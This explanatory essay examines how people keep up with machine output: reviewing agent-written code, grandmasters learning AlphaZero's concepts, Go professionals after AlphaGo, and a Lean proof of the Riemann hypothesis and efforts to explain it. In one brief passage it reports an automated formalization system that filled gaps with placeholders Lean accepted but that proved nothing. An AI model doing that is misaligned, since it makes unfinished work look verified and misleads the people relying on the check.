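Suppose a team's agents write 5,000 lines a day and its engineers can read 4,000. After 20 working days, 20,000 lines are waiting, which is five days of reading. If the team stops the agents for those five days, the engineers catch up, but the backlog starts to grow again as soon as the agents restart. To keep up, the team has to stop the agents for one week in every five. The agents then average 4,000 lines a day, so the team gives up all the output beyond what its engineers can read.

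Keeping up with agents becomes harder as they improve. If their output grew fiftyfold, as the median OpenAI researcher's token count did in seven months, this team could let its agents run for only about eight minutes of an eight-hour day. It could instead employ more than sixty times as many engineers, but each would then understand only a small part of the program. The code also changes while people read it, so some of what they learn is soon out of date.

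When code arrives in a continuous stream, then, the gap behaves more like one of bandwidth than of speed, even though each line is easy to understand. Reviewers have to read less, either by compressing the program or by choosing which parts deserve attention. Anthropic's Claude Code team does the latter. According to the programmer Simon Willison, its engineers still review critical changes by hand and increasingly leave the outer layers of the product to automated review. This saves a lot of reading, but someone needs some understanding of the whole program to know which changes are critical. For example, a new form on a web page may look like part of an outer layer but pass unchecked input to the code that handles payments.

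## AlphaZero's chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Chess is a good way to test whether people can learn ideas that a machine discovered first. Programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, ratings measure whether a player improves, and centuries of recorded games show which ideas are old. Moves are also quick to read. A grandmaster can read "queen to c1" in a second and study the board for an hour, so if she still can't see the point of the move, the amount of material isn't the reason.

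### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to look ahead. It tries a promising move, then a likely reply, then an answer to that reply, and uses the network's estimate of each new position to correct its estimates of the earlier ones. After many such trials, AlphaZero plays the move that looks strongest.

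During training, the network learns to predict both the move the search chooses and the result of the game, so it comes to make in one step some judgements that at first took thousands of trials. Strong players develop a similar ability, and often feel that a move is right before calculating anything. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found close matches between the network's internal state and many concepts that human players use.

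AlphaZero also plays moves that those concepts don't easily explain. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which four elite players tried to learn the ideas behind some of these moves. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three possible sources of superhuman ability: more computation, new ways of reasoning about what people already know, and knowledge that people don't have.

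These sources of AlphaZero's strength suggest different gaps. If AlphaZero finds a move only by examining more positions than a person can, the person has a speed gap. If the move depends on new reasoning or new knowledge, the person has a knowledge gap, or possibly an intelligence gap if the best teaching fails. Schut and colleagues concentrated on new reasoning and new knowledge because a person can't acquire a machine's computing capacity.

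### Finding new ideas inside the network

Schut and colleagues had no list of unknown ideas to look for, so they collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. If two versions that strong disagree, the right move probably depends on something the program learned late in training.

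Schut and colleagues then treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal state. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers they studied. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find a direction, they compared the line of play that the search had chosen with an inferior line, and solved this problem:

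minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the direction, z⁺ₜ is the internal state after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the state after t moves of the inferior one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero, which removes irrelevant information. If the state had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 1) in the inferior one, the direction (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 1, because it picks out the second number, the only one that differs. In practice the scores have to differ by some margin, because otherwise an all-zero direction would satisfy every condition.

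A good plan may instead consist of preventing something, and for those cases the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen line with inferior lines that branched off one or more moves later, which makes an accidental match less likely.

Many of the resulting directions aren't useful for teaching, because they represent concepts that players already know or that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each direction could help another network. The student was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions, then tested it on others.

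Students taught this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

A final test looked for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the basic patterns of activity from each set. They then tried to rebuild each direction from a limited number of those patterns:

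novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. The teachability step had removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

The novelty test shows that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but this does not prove that nobody had thought of it. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get a chance to use it. The difference between the two sets of games was also modest. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

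One of the surviving ideas appears in a position where most players would press their attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to AlphaZero's calculations it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

### The study with four grandmasters

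The four grandmasters who took part had all held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of rated players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In phase 1 the grandmasters solved puzzles without help. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what any concept was, so the researchers did not need to invent new words for machine concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

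| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". Even after seeing one solution, a player described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

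In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved the same bishop to g5 instead. Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

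The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. In another of the puzzles, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster explained the queen move well, pointing out that it guarded one pawn, kept out an enemy knight and prepared the later sacrifice. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

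The players in the study could explain individual moves once they had seen them, and they found some similar moves in new positions. But nobody could state the general idea precisely enough to teach it in a sentence.

### How strong the evidence is

Eleven more solved puzzles is a small gain, and luck could explain part of it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

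Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain may still be significant, but by a much narrower margin.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, which guards against a systematic difference in difficulty. But the players may have improved without learning any particular concept. After seeing a dozen quiet, counterintuitive moves in phase 2, they could have started looking for that kind of move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players already search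 for unusual ideas.

That is plausible, but the researchers could have checked it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. They did run this comparison with the student networks, which learned more from the concept's own examples. We don't know how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the concepts and how much from general practice with AlphaZero's style.

The concepts were also unusually good candidates for teaching, because each had already helped a network. A success rate for them is therefore weak evidence of how much of what AlphaZero has learned could be taught to people. The other 97.6% of directions didn't necessarily contain knowledge that people can't learn, since many were familiar ideas or quirks of one position. The method was also limited to concepts that match a single direction, so it may miss plans that depend on several ideas at once.

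The result is also hard to extend to weaker players. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they expected the new ideas to be just beyond what such players could work out alone. A club player might need years of ordinary chess training before being able to solve the same puzzles, so failing them would not show whether the concept itself was too hard. The grandmasters' remaining errors are ambiguous too, because they had limited time with the examples and could not play moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply.

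No larger study with a control group seems to have followed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The network therefore seems to depart from human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move. This is a reason to expect more unfamiliar ideas, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone could learn them.

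### Move 37

Go players met a similar problem before chess players did. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, also combined neural networks with search, but it first learned from human games, according to Google DeepMind's page on the program.

In 2016, commentators took move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol (counting both players' moves) for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it once in 10,000 times, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022). The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players often made shoulder hits on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made this one on the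 fifth, which was traditionally thought to let the opponent secure too much territory between the stone and the edge.

Players later explained that the stone's influence over the centre was worth more than the territory it gave up, partly because it worked with AlphaGo's other stones. Any competent player can follow that reasoning, which counts against the claim that such moves can never be explained. But AlphaGo output only the move, and the players' explanation may leave out some of what made it good. The explanation also doesn't tell a player exactly when influence over the centre is worth giving up territory. AlphaGo determined this for one position by evaluating the positions that could follow.

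### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Whether players learned anything general from such moves should show up in their later games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the program's own choice:

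quality = 100% − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the human move)

If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97%. Average move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared.

Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, so novel moves became almost as good as other moves on average.

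Players' access to AI programs seems to have caused at least part of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, an analysis of millions of decisions by elite chess players, summarises earlier work on Go by Choi and colleagues in which move quality stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. The paper also mentions a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. However, military service may also have interfered with their practice.

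The timing is interesting because professionals had been able to study AlphaGo's games since 2016. An earlier paper by Shin and two co-authors suggests that the free program made the difference because it showed the reasoning behind a move and not just the move. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts this explanation. Such programs display possible continuations with an estimated chance of winning for each, much like the lines that the grandmasters saw in phase 2. A player could also use the free program to analyze any position, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them.

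### Copying and understanding

Players can make better moves by memorising a program's moves, without understanding the game any better. Shin and colleagues used several tests to check whether memorisation explained the improvement. When they removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of their data, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained. Players improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. The rise in novelty remained after the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, so players weren't just repeating novelties from those games.

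These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but not every kind. Go players learn many standard sequences for a single corner, and they can use a memorised one even when the rest of the board is new. Programs also often rate several moves as nearly equal, so a player who memorised one program's second choice would appear to be thinking independently.

Shin and colleagues studied only the first 60 moves of each game, because their earlier work had found that learning from AI was concentrated there. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the Go player tuesdaybornwhale objects that these moves almost never decide a game and are largely patterns that players know by heart. On this view, professionals have memorised better openings but play the decisive part of the game no better than before.

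The lack of improvement after move 60 is good evidence against a general rise in skill, but it doesn't show that players merely copied AI openings. Opening play relies heavily on broad judgements, such as how much the centre is worth, which a player can apply in many games. Later play depends more on exact calculation in one position. Players who understood AI's general ideas but couldn't match its calculation would also improve mainly in the opening.

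The range of openings has changed less than the novelty figures might suggest. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted sharply in 2018 and then went back to changing at its earlier pace, and no new families of openings appeared. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because players can choose the same first moves as before and follow them with something new. Beheim's findings suggest that AI refined human opening theory more than it replaced it.

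Players' own reports are mixed. A forum post by towforce, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which a leading professional named Kim describes learning from AI as "more about developing a gut feeling" than reasoning through each move. In the same article, Lee Sedol complains about copying moves from an answer key. A gut feeling may still be knowledge, since human experts have always had trouble putting some of what they know into words. But it meets only part of the definition of understanding, because the player can use the idea without being able to explain it.

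Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. A match can mean that the player and the program each found a good move, so this figure isn't good evidence of copying. In the 2023 study, about 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's, and many of those were played decades before the program existed, though the two figures may cover different parts of the game.

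People can also overestimate what they have learned. A commenter on Ashe Vazquez Nuñez's LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* compares reviewing a game with AI to checking a proof. A player may see at once why the recommended move is good even if she couldn't have found it herself. The grandmaster study partly avoided this problem by testing players on new puzzles. Collins (2026), in *We will happily disempower ourselves*, quotes Vazquez Nuñez on students at a Go school who looked at an AI program on a second screen when they got stuck in a game. These students missed the chance to practice finding moves in difficult positions.

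### The search that people can't reproduce

A player who has learned an idea from AlphaZero still has to check whether it works in the current position. In the queen sacrifice, the result depended on whether one pawn had moved. AlphaZero can check such details by searching, but people can do only a little of this in their heads.

Shin and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each move it assessed. A professional Go player examining one continuation every ten seconds would need almost 28 hours for a single move. She could finish with unlimited time and a notebook, so the obstacle is partly that she is slower than KataGo. But, as with running a language model by hand, this would verify the move without necessarily giving her a general reason for it.

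Some positions may have no general reason behind their result. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Human experts who play through them often can't see any plan. Someone may yet discover a concept that makes these endings easier to follow. But if the result depends on a huge number of unrelated cases, a more intelligent mind would have no short explanation either, and people's failure to find one wouldn't show an intelligence gap.

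Search also helps explain why professionals remain so much weaker than the programs even after learning from them. Beheim gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught successor to AlphaGo, and says that no human has passed 3,900. A difference of 1,285 Elo points means that the human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. Professionals can learn from such programs which moves deserve attention, but during a game they still have to check those moves by their own calculation in limited time.

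## The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, computers checked every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, but nobody could yet explain the whole argument. By contrast, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could follow some of its ideas but could not fully check them in their heads.

The hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and many mathematicians wanted more from a proof than confirmation that it is true. *Bernhard Riemann* (2026) quotes a 1991 interview with André Weil, who had proved a related theorem. Weil, then 86, recalled that when he was young he had hoped to prove the hypothesis, and that later he still hoped to read and understand a proof.

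### The statement

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

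Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The sum has a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points, called the nontrivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions an online database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all with real part 1/2. No list of examples can rule out an exception among the zeros not on it.

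Each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part a, the wave's height grows roughly like xᵃ, so a single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually push the error far beyond the square root of x.

The new proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are close relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

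### What a Lean check establishes

To prove a theorem in Lean, an author states it in Lean's language and writes instructions for deriving it. Lean expands the instructions into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. A reader who trusts the kernel does not need to trust the author or the AI system that wrote the instructions.

The code could still prove the wrong thing. If an author defines "prime" incorrectly, a flawless proof may have nothing to do with primes. Eight days before the Riemann proof came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions for judging any AI-written Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug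 in the kernel.

Computers can largely answer the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first. That question was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained it. Fukui (2026) concludes in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that a referee no longer needs to check such a proof line by line. People still have to decide beforehand what the formal statement should be, and work out afterwards why the theorem is true.

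A Lean proof also doesn't establish that a written version of the proof is correct. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the two proofs do not correspond, so a reader who studies the written proof is studying something that Lean never checked.

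Writing a proof in Lean can help a person understand their own argument. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a proof of a well-known conjecture about magic squares, and a reviewer suggested trying it in Lean. AI agents did most of the typing. In the last step, Fukui had to state a claim separately that the manuscript had glossed over, and then saw that the manuscript didn't prove it.

### Twelve days in November and December

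Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files with a total of 17,374,215 lines, and a four-page note but no paper. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and did not think it appropriate to post an enormous unreadable document.

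The machine checks took hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that every file had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. A second, independently written kernel then checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

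Explaining the proof has taken longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide covers only the zeta function, and Rubinstein describes it as a work in progress. It had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition had passed all of Rubinstein's checks by 26 November.

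By the end of the month, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) had also presented the proof at full length in ordinary mathematical language. It follows Sernau's arrangement for about 700 pages and relies on published theorems instead of the Lean code. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge to a crowd of hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A day later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one estimate unproved.

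### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis. The estimate concerns a sum over primes. Slightly simplified, Liu's version is:

R(x) = Σ Λ(n) × (1 − χ(n)) × (1/n − 1/x) − log x − c, summing over n up to x

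Λ(n) is the logarithm of p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise, so only primes and their powers count. χ(n) follows a repeating pattern that is 1 for about half the primes and −1 for the rest. The factor 1 − χ(n) therefore removes half of them and doubles the others. The sum should come to about log x + c, where c is a constant, and R(x) is the error. The hard part of the proof shows that for any small positive number δ, once x is large enough,

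R(x) ≤ C × x^(−1/2 + δ)

where C is another constant.

Suppose zeta had a zero with real part 0.6. It would add a wave about x^(−0.4) high to R(x). If δ is 0.05, the estimate allows R(x) to reach only about x^(−0.45). When x is 10⁴⁰, the wave's peaks are around 10⁻¹⁶ and the limit is around 10⁻¹⁸, so the peaks are about a hundred times too high. This ratio keeps growing with x, so no constant C can make up for it. The estimate limits R(x) only from above, but this is enough because the wave has peaks as well as troughs. Choosing χ carefully prevents its own zeros from cancelling the wave.

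This rules out zeros with a real part above 1/2. Zeros below 1/2 have mirror images above it, so they can't exist either.

The hard estimate adapts an older method. Weil's theorem was a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler way to prove cases of it. To limit the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution and arranged for each zero to count m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

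N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D / m

Fukui reports that Alpöge set out to transfer Stepanov's method to the original hypothesis. The difficulty is that ordinary whole numbers offer no obvious way to make something count m times. The new proof uses a chain of m operations called theta lifts, which turn one family of highly symmetric functions (automorphic forms) into another. It then estimates a determinant, a number that measures the volume these functions span, in two ways. One calculation gives an upper limit in which the prime error R(x) appears m times. The other gives a lower limit, using a more elaborate version of the fact that a whole number other than zero is at least 1 in size. Leaving out many details, the result is:

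−E₂ ≤ log(determinant) ≤ E₁ − m × R(x), and therefore R(x) ≤ (E₁ + E₂) / m

E₁ and E₂ collect the other errors, which the proof shows are small enough to fit into the factor x^δ. Claude suggested making the chain about √x links long, and dividing by √x gives the x^(−1/2) that the hypothesis requires.

### The parts people can explain

This outline gives a general reason for the result, but it doesn't explain why E₁ and E₂ are small. Showing that they are takes up nearly all of the proof. In Liu's text, the final steps from the estimate to the zeros take seven of about 700 pages.

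Rubinstein's guide shows in detail how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main estimate. It reduces that estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. It also identifies what it takes from the Lean code. Holtz shortens the last steps further by using averages of the sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She also restates what remains of the hard estimate in a simpler setting, but says she does not derive it.

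If Liu's text is correct, mathematicians no longer need Lean for the estimate, but by early December no specialist seems to have vouched for the text. AI systems helped Liu draft, reason through and audit it, and the Lean certification of Alpöge's code doesn't cover it. For now, people can explain the final steps in full and the determinant argument in outline, but most still rely on Lean for the estimate itself.

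Much of the difficulty is that readers lack the background. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An expert on the zeta function may never have worked with theta lifts, and an expert on theta lifts may know little about the Selmer groups that Liu uses to find the lower limit. Learning any one of these subjects can take a mathematician years. A team of specialists could cover all of them sooner, but each member might still understand only part of the proof.

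### Reading time and the shorter proof

At ten words a line and 240 words a minute, reading the three Lean versions straight through would take:

| Version | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 11,800 |
| Readable rewriting | 300,000 | 208 |
| Compact rewriting | 76,000 | 53 |

The original would take one person more than six years of full-time work, and the compact version about a week and a half.

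Nobody can read a proof at that speed. A line of Lean is often mainly names, and the reader has to look up what each one refers to. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the original files, shows that the longest chain of files that build on one another is 203 files long. A single line may also make Lean search for a proof of a small step, and the reader has to reconstruct what it found. At one minute per line, the compact version would take about 1,270 hours, or eight months of full-time work, and the original more than 150 years.

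Even a reader who finished the proof might have verified it without understanding it. A team can divide the checking, but somebody still has to see how the parts fit together. Mathematicians had this difficulty before AI. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. As Fukui notes, no referee read all of it, and a missing case stayed open for two decades after mathematicians announced that the proof was complete.

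The rewrite shortened the original by a factor of about 220, counting all the lines of the original but only the lines of code in the compact version. If comments and blank lines count in both, Fukui's totals give a factor of about 150.

Shortening the proof took only five days, and the shorter version proves exactly the same theorems, which is good evidence for the bandwidth explanation. Most of the first proof's length was avoidable, although Gödel's speed-up theorem shows that some short statements have only enormous proofs in a given system.

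Lean code can be very long even when experts understand the mathematics well. Fukui writes that in September 2026 Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of more than 13 million lines. Number theorists had accepted and studied a proof of that theorem since 1995, when it filled one issue of a journal. So we can infer little about how hard the ideas in the Riemann proof are from its 17 million lines.

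*Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami et al., 2026) examined how the proof was shortened. It traced named definitions and theorems, which Lean users call declarations, from a tidied copy of the original to a shorter version based on Sernau's readable edition. Deleting every declaration that the main theorems didn't need would have removed only 2.8% of the declaration lines in the tidied copy. Of the 26,018 declarations in the shorter version, just 47 matched one in the tidied copy by name and statement.

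Deleting text alone could therefore have shortened the original proof very little. The shorter proof has about a thirty-third as many declarations, but their average length is almost the same, at 13.6 lines compared with 13.5. This suggests that the rewriting removed steps instead of packing them into denser code, which should help a reader. Some of the reduction may come from proving a general result once where the original had many near-copies. Takamatsu and colleagues do not say why the new proof is shorter.

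But a shorter proof helps people understand only if they read it and can follow it. Sernau writes of his version, "No mathematician has read it through." No one has made public how he, his colleagues and Claude divided the work, so an AI system may have done most of the compression without any person learning why it was possible. Specialists have had the short version for less than two weeks. If they study it for a year and still can't explain the estimate, length was a smaller obstacle than it now seems.

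### Proofs that experts absorbed sooner

Experts have absorbed several other machine proofs much faster. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians published a companion paper for human readers the same day, after checking the proof and having to discuss, simplify and improve it. The model had used class field towers, a tool from number theory that few people would have expected in a geometry problem. Once the model had made the connection, people who knew number theory could follow it.

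People understood the disproof first and then had trouble formally verifying it, the reverse of what happened with the Riemann proof. Park describes an automated attempt to formalize it in Lean that failed because Mathlib lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed the formalization only by assuming the two deepest number theory results that the disproof relies on.

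In October an Anthropic model found a faster method for the 3SUM problem, which asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could do substantially better. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified the model's proof and then strengthened the result. Their stronger result is better evidence that they understood the proof than a clear summary would be, because they had to adapt the argument to get it.

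Experts have also come to understand the machine proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on most random inputs. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has come to understand a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain systems of polynomials can always be undone by other polynomials. A computer can easily verify such a counterexample by confirming that the system meets the conjecture's condition and sends two different points to the same place, but understanding how anyone could have found it takes more work.

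These comparisons favour the bandwidth and knowledge explanations. The proofs were apparently short enough for a few experts to work through, and those experts already had most of the background. But people absorb the easiest proofs first, so these cases don't show that people can absorb every machine proof.

A closer comparison comes from 20 November, when Alpöge was involved in three results. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), a post from that day, ranked them by how digested they were. The first was a readable proof that an idealised fluid without friction can break down in finite time. The second was a similar result for fluids with friction, with a clear general strategy but a paper that needed more work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. All three relied heavily on AI, so AI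 use alone doesn't explain why the Riemann proof was so much harder to follow. Effort had also gone into making the paper on the first result readable.

### Tao's account of digestion

Three months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) gave a fuller account of digestion in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and repeatedly finds that it leaves something out. Solutions can be wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so somebody has to explain it. A clear explanation achieves little until other mathematicians absorb the result and use it in their own work. Finally, important results should reach textbooks, with the most suitable proof replacing the first one.

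AI has accelerated the first two stages most. Tao expects finished work to pile up before each later stage, a problem he calls "proof indigestion". Software teams have the same problem when agents write code faster than engineers can review it. Mathematicians can more easily let the work wait, because a theorem stays true even if no one can explain it. Engineers may have to repair unexplained code as soon as the next day.

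Models can also help with explanation. Tao cites a test in which four AI systems tried ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and experts graded the results for correctness and clarity. On seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. But Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often explains trivial points at length and covers the new ideas too briefly.

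Tao also warns that a proof can be too easy to read. When a human author struggles with a step, there are usually signs of it in the text, perhaps an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and the reader knows where to slow down. Tao learned a great deal from struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers. If an AI system makes every step look equally easy, a reader may get through the proof comfortably but learn less from it. This is plausible, but Tao's evidence is his own experience rather than an experiment, and beginners may well need the easier version.

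He proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", he writes, even if a computer has verified it. By Alpöge's own account of what he had mastered, his proof did not meet this standard when he released it. But because he released it anyway, Rubinstein, Sernau and Liu could start work within days. A better rule might be to publish such proofs at once and give full credit only after someone has explained them.

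### Whether a proof must give people insight

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Tao. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight into why the theorem is true. Until recently, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the main ideas behind it. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they could go through it themselves. De Toffoli and Duede think the Lean files don't give readers such a reason.

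The part about trust is the weaker half of the argument. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without taking Alpöge's word for it. They still have to trust the kernel and the machine, but readers of an ordinary proof have to trust the theorems it cites and their own attention over hundreds of pages. Several independently written kernels have accepted the proof, which makes a shared bug very unlikely.

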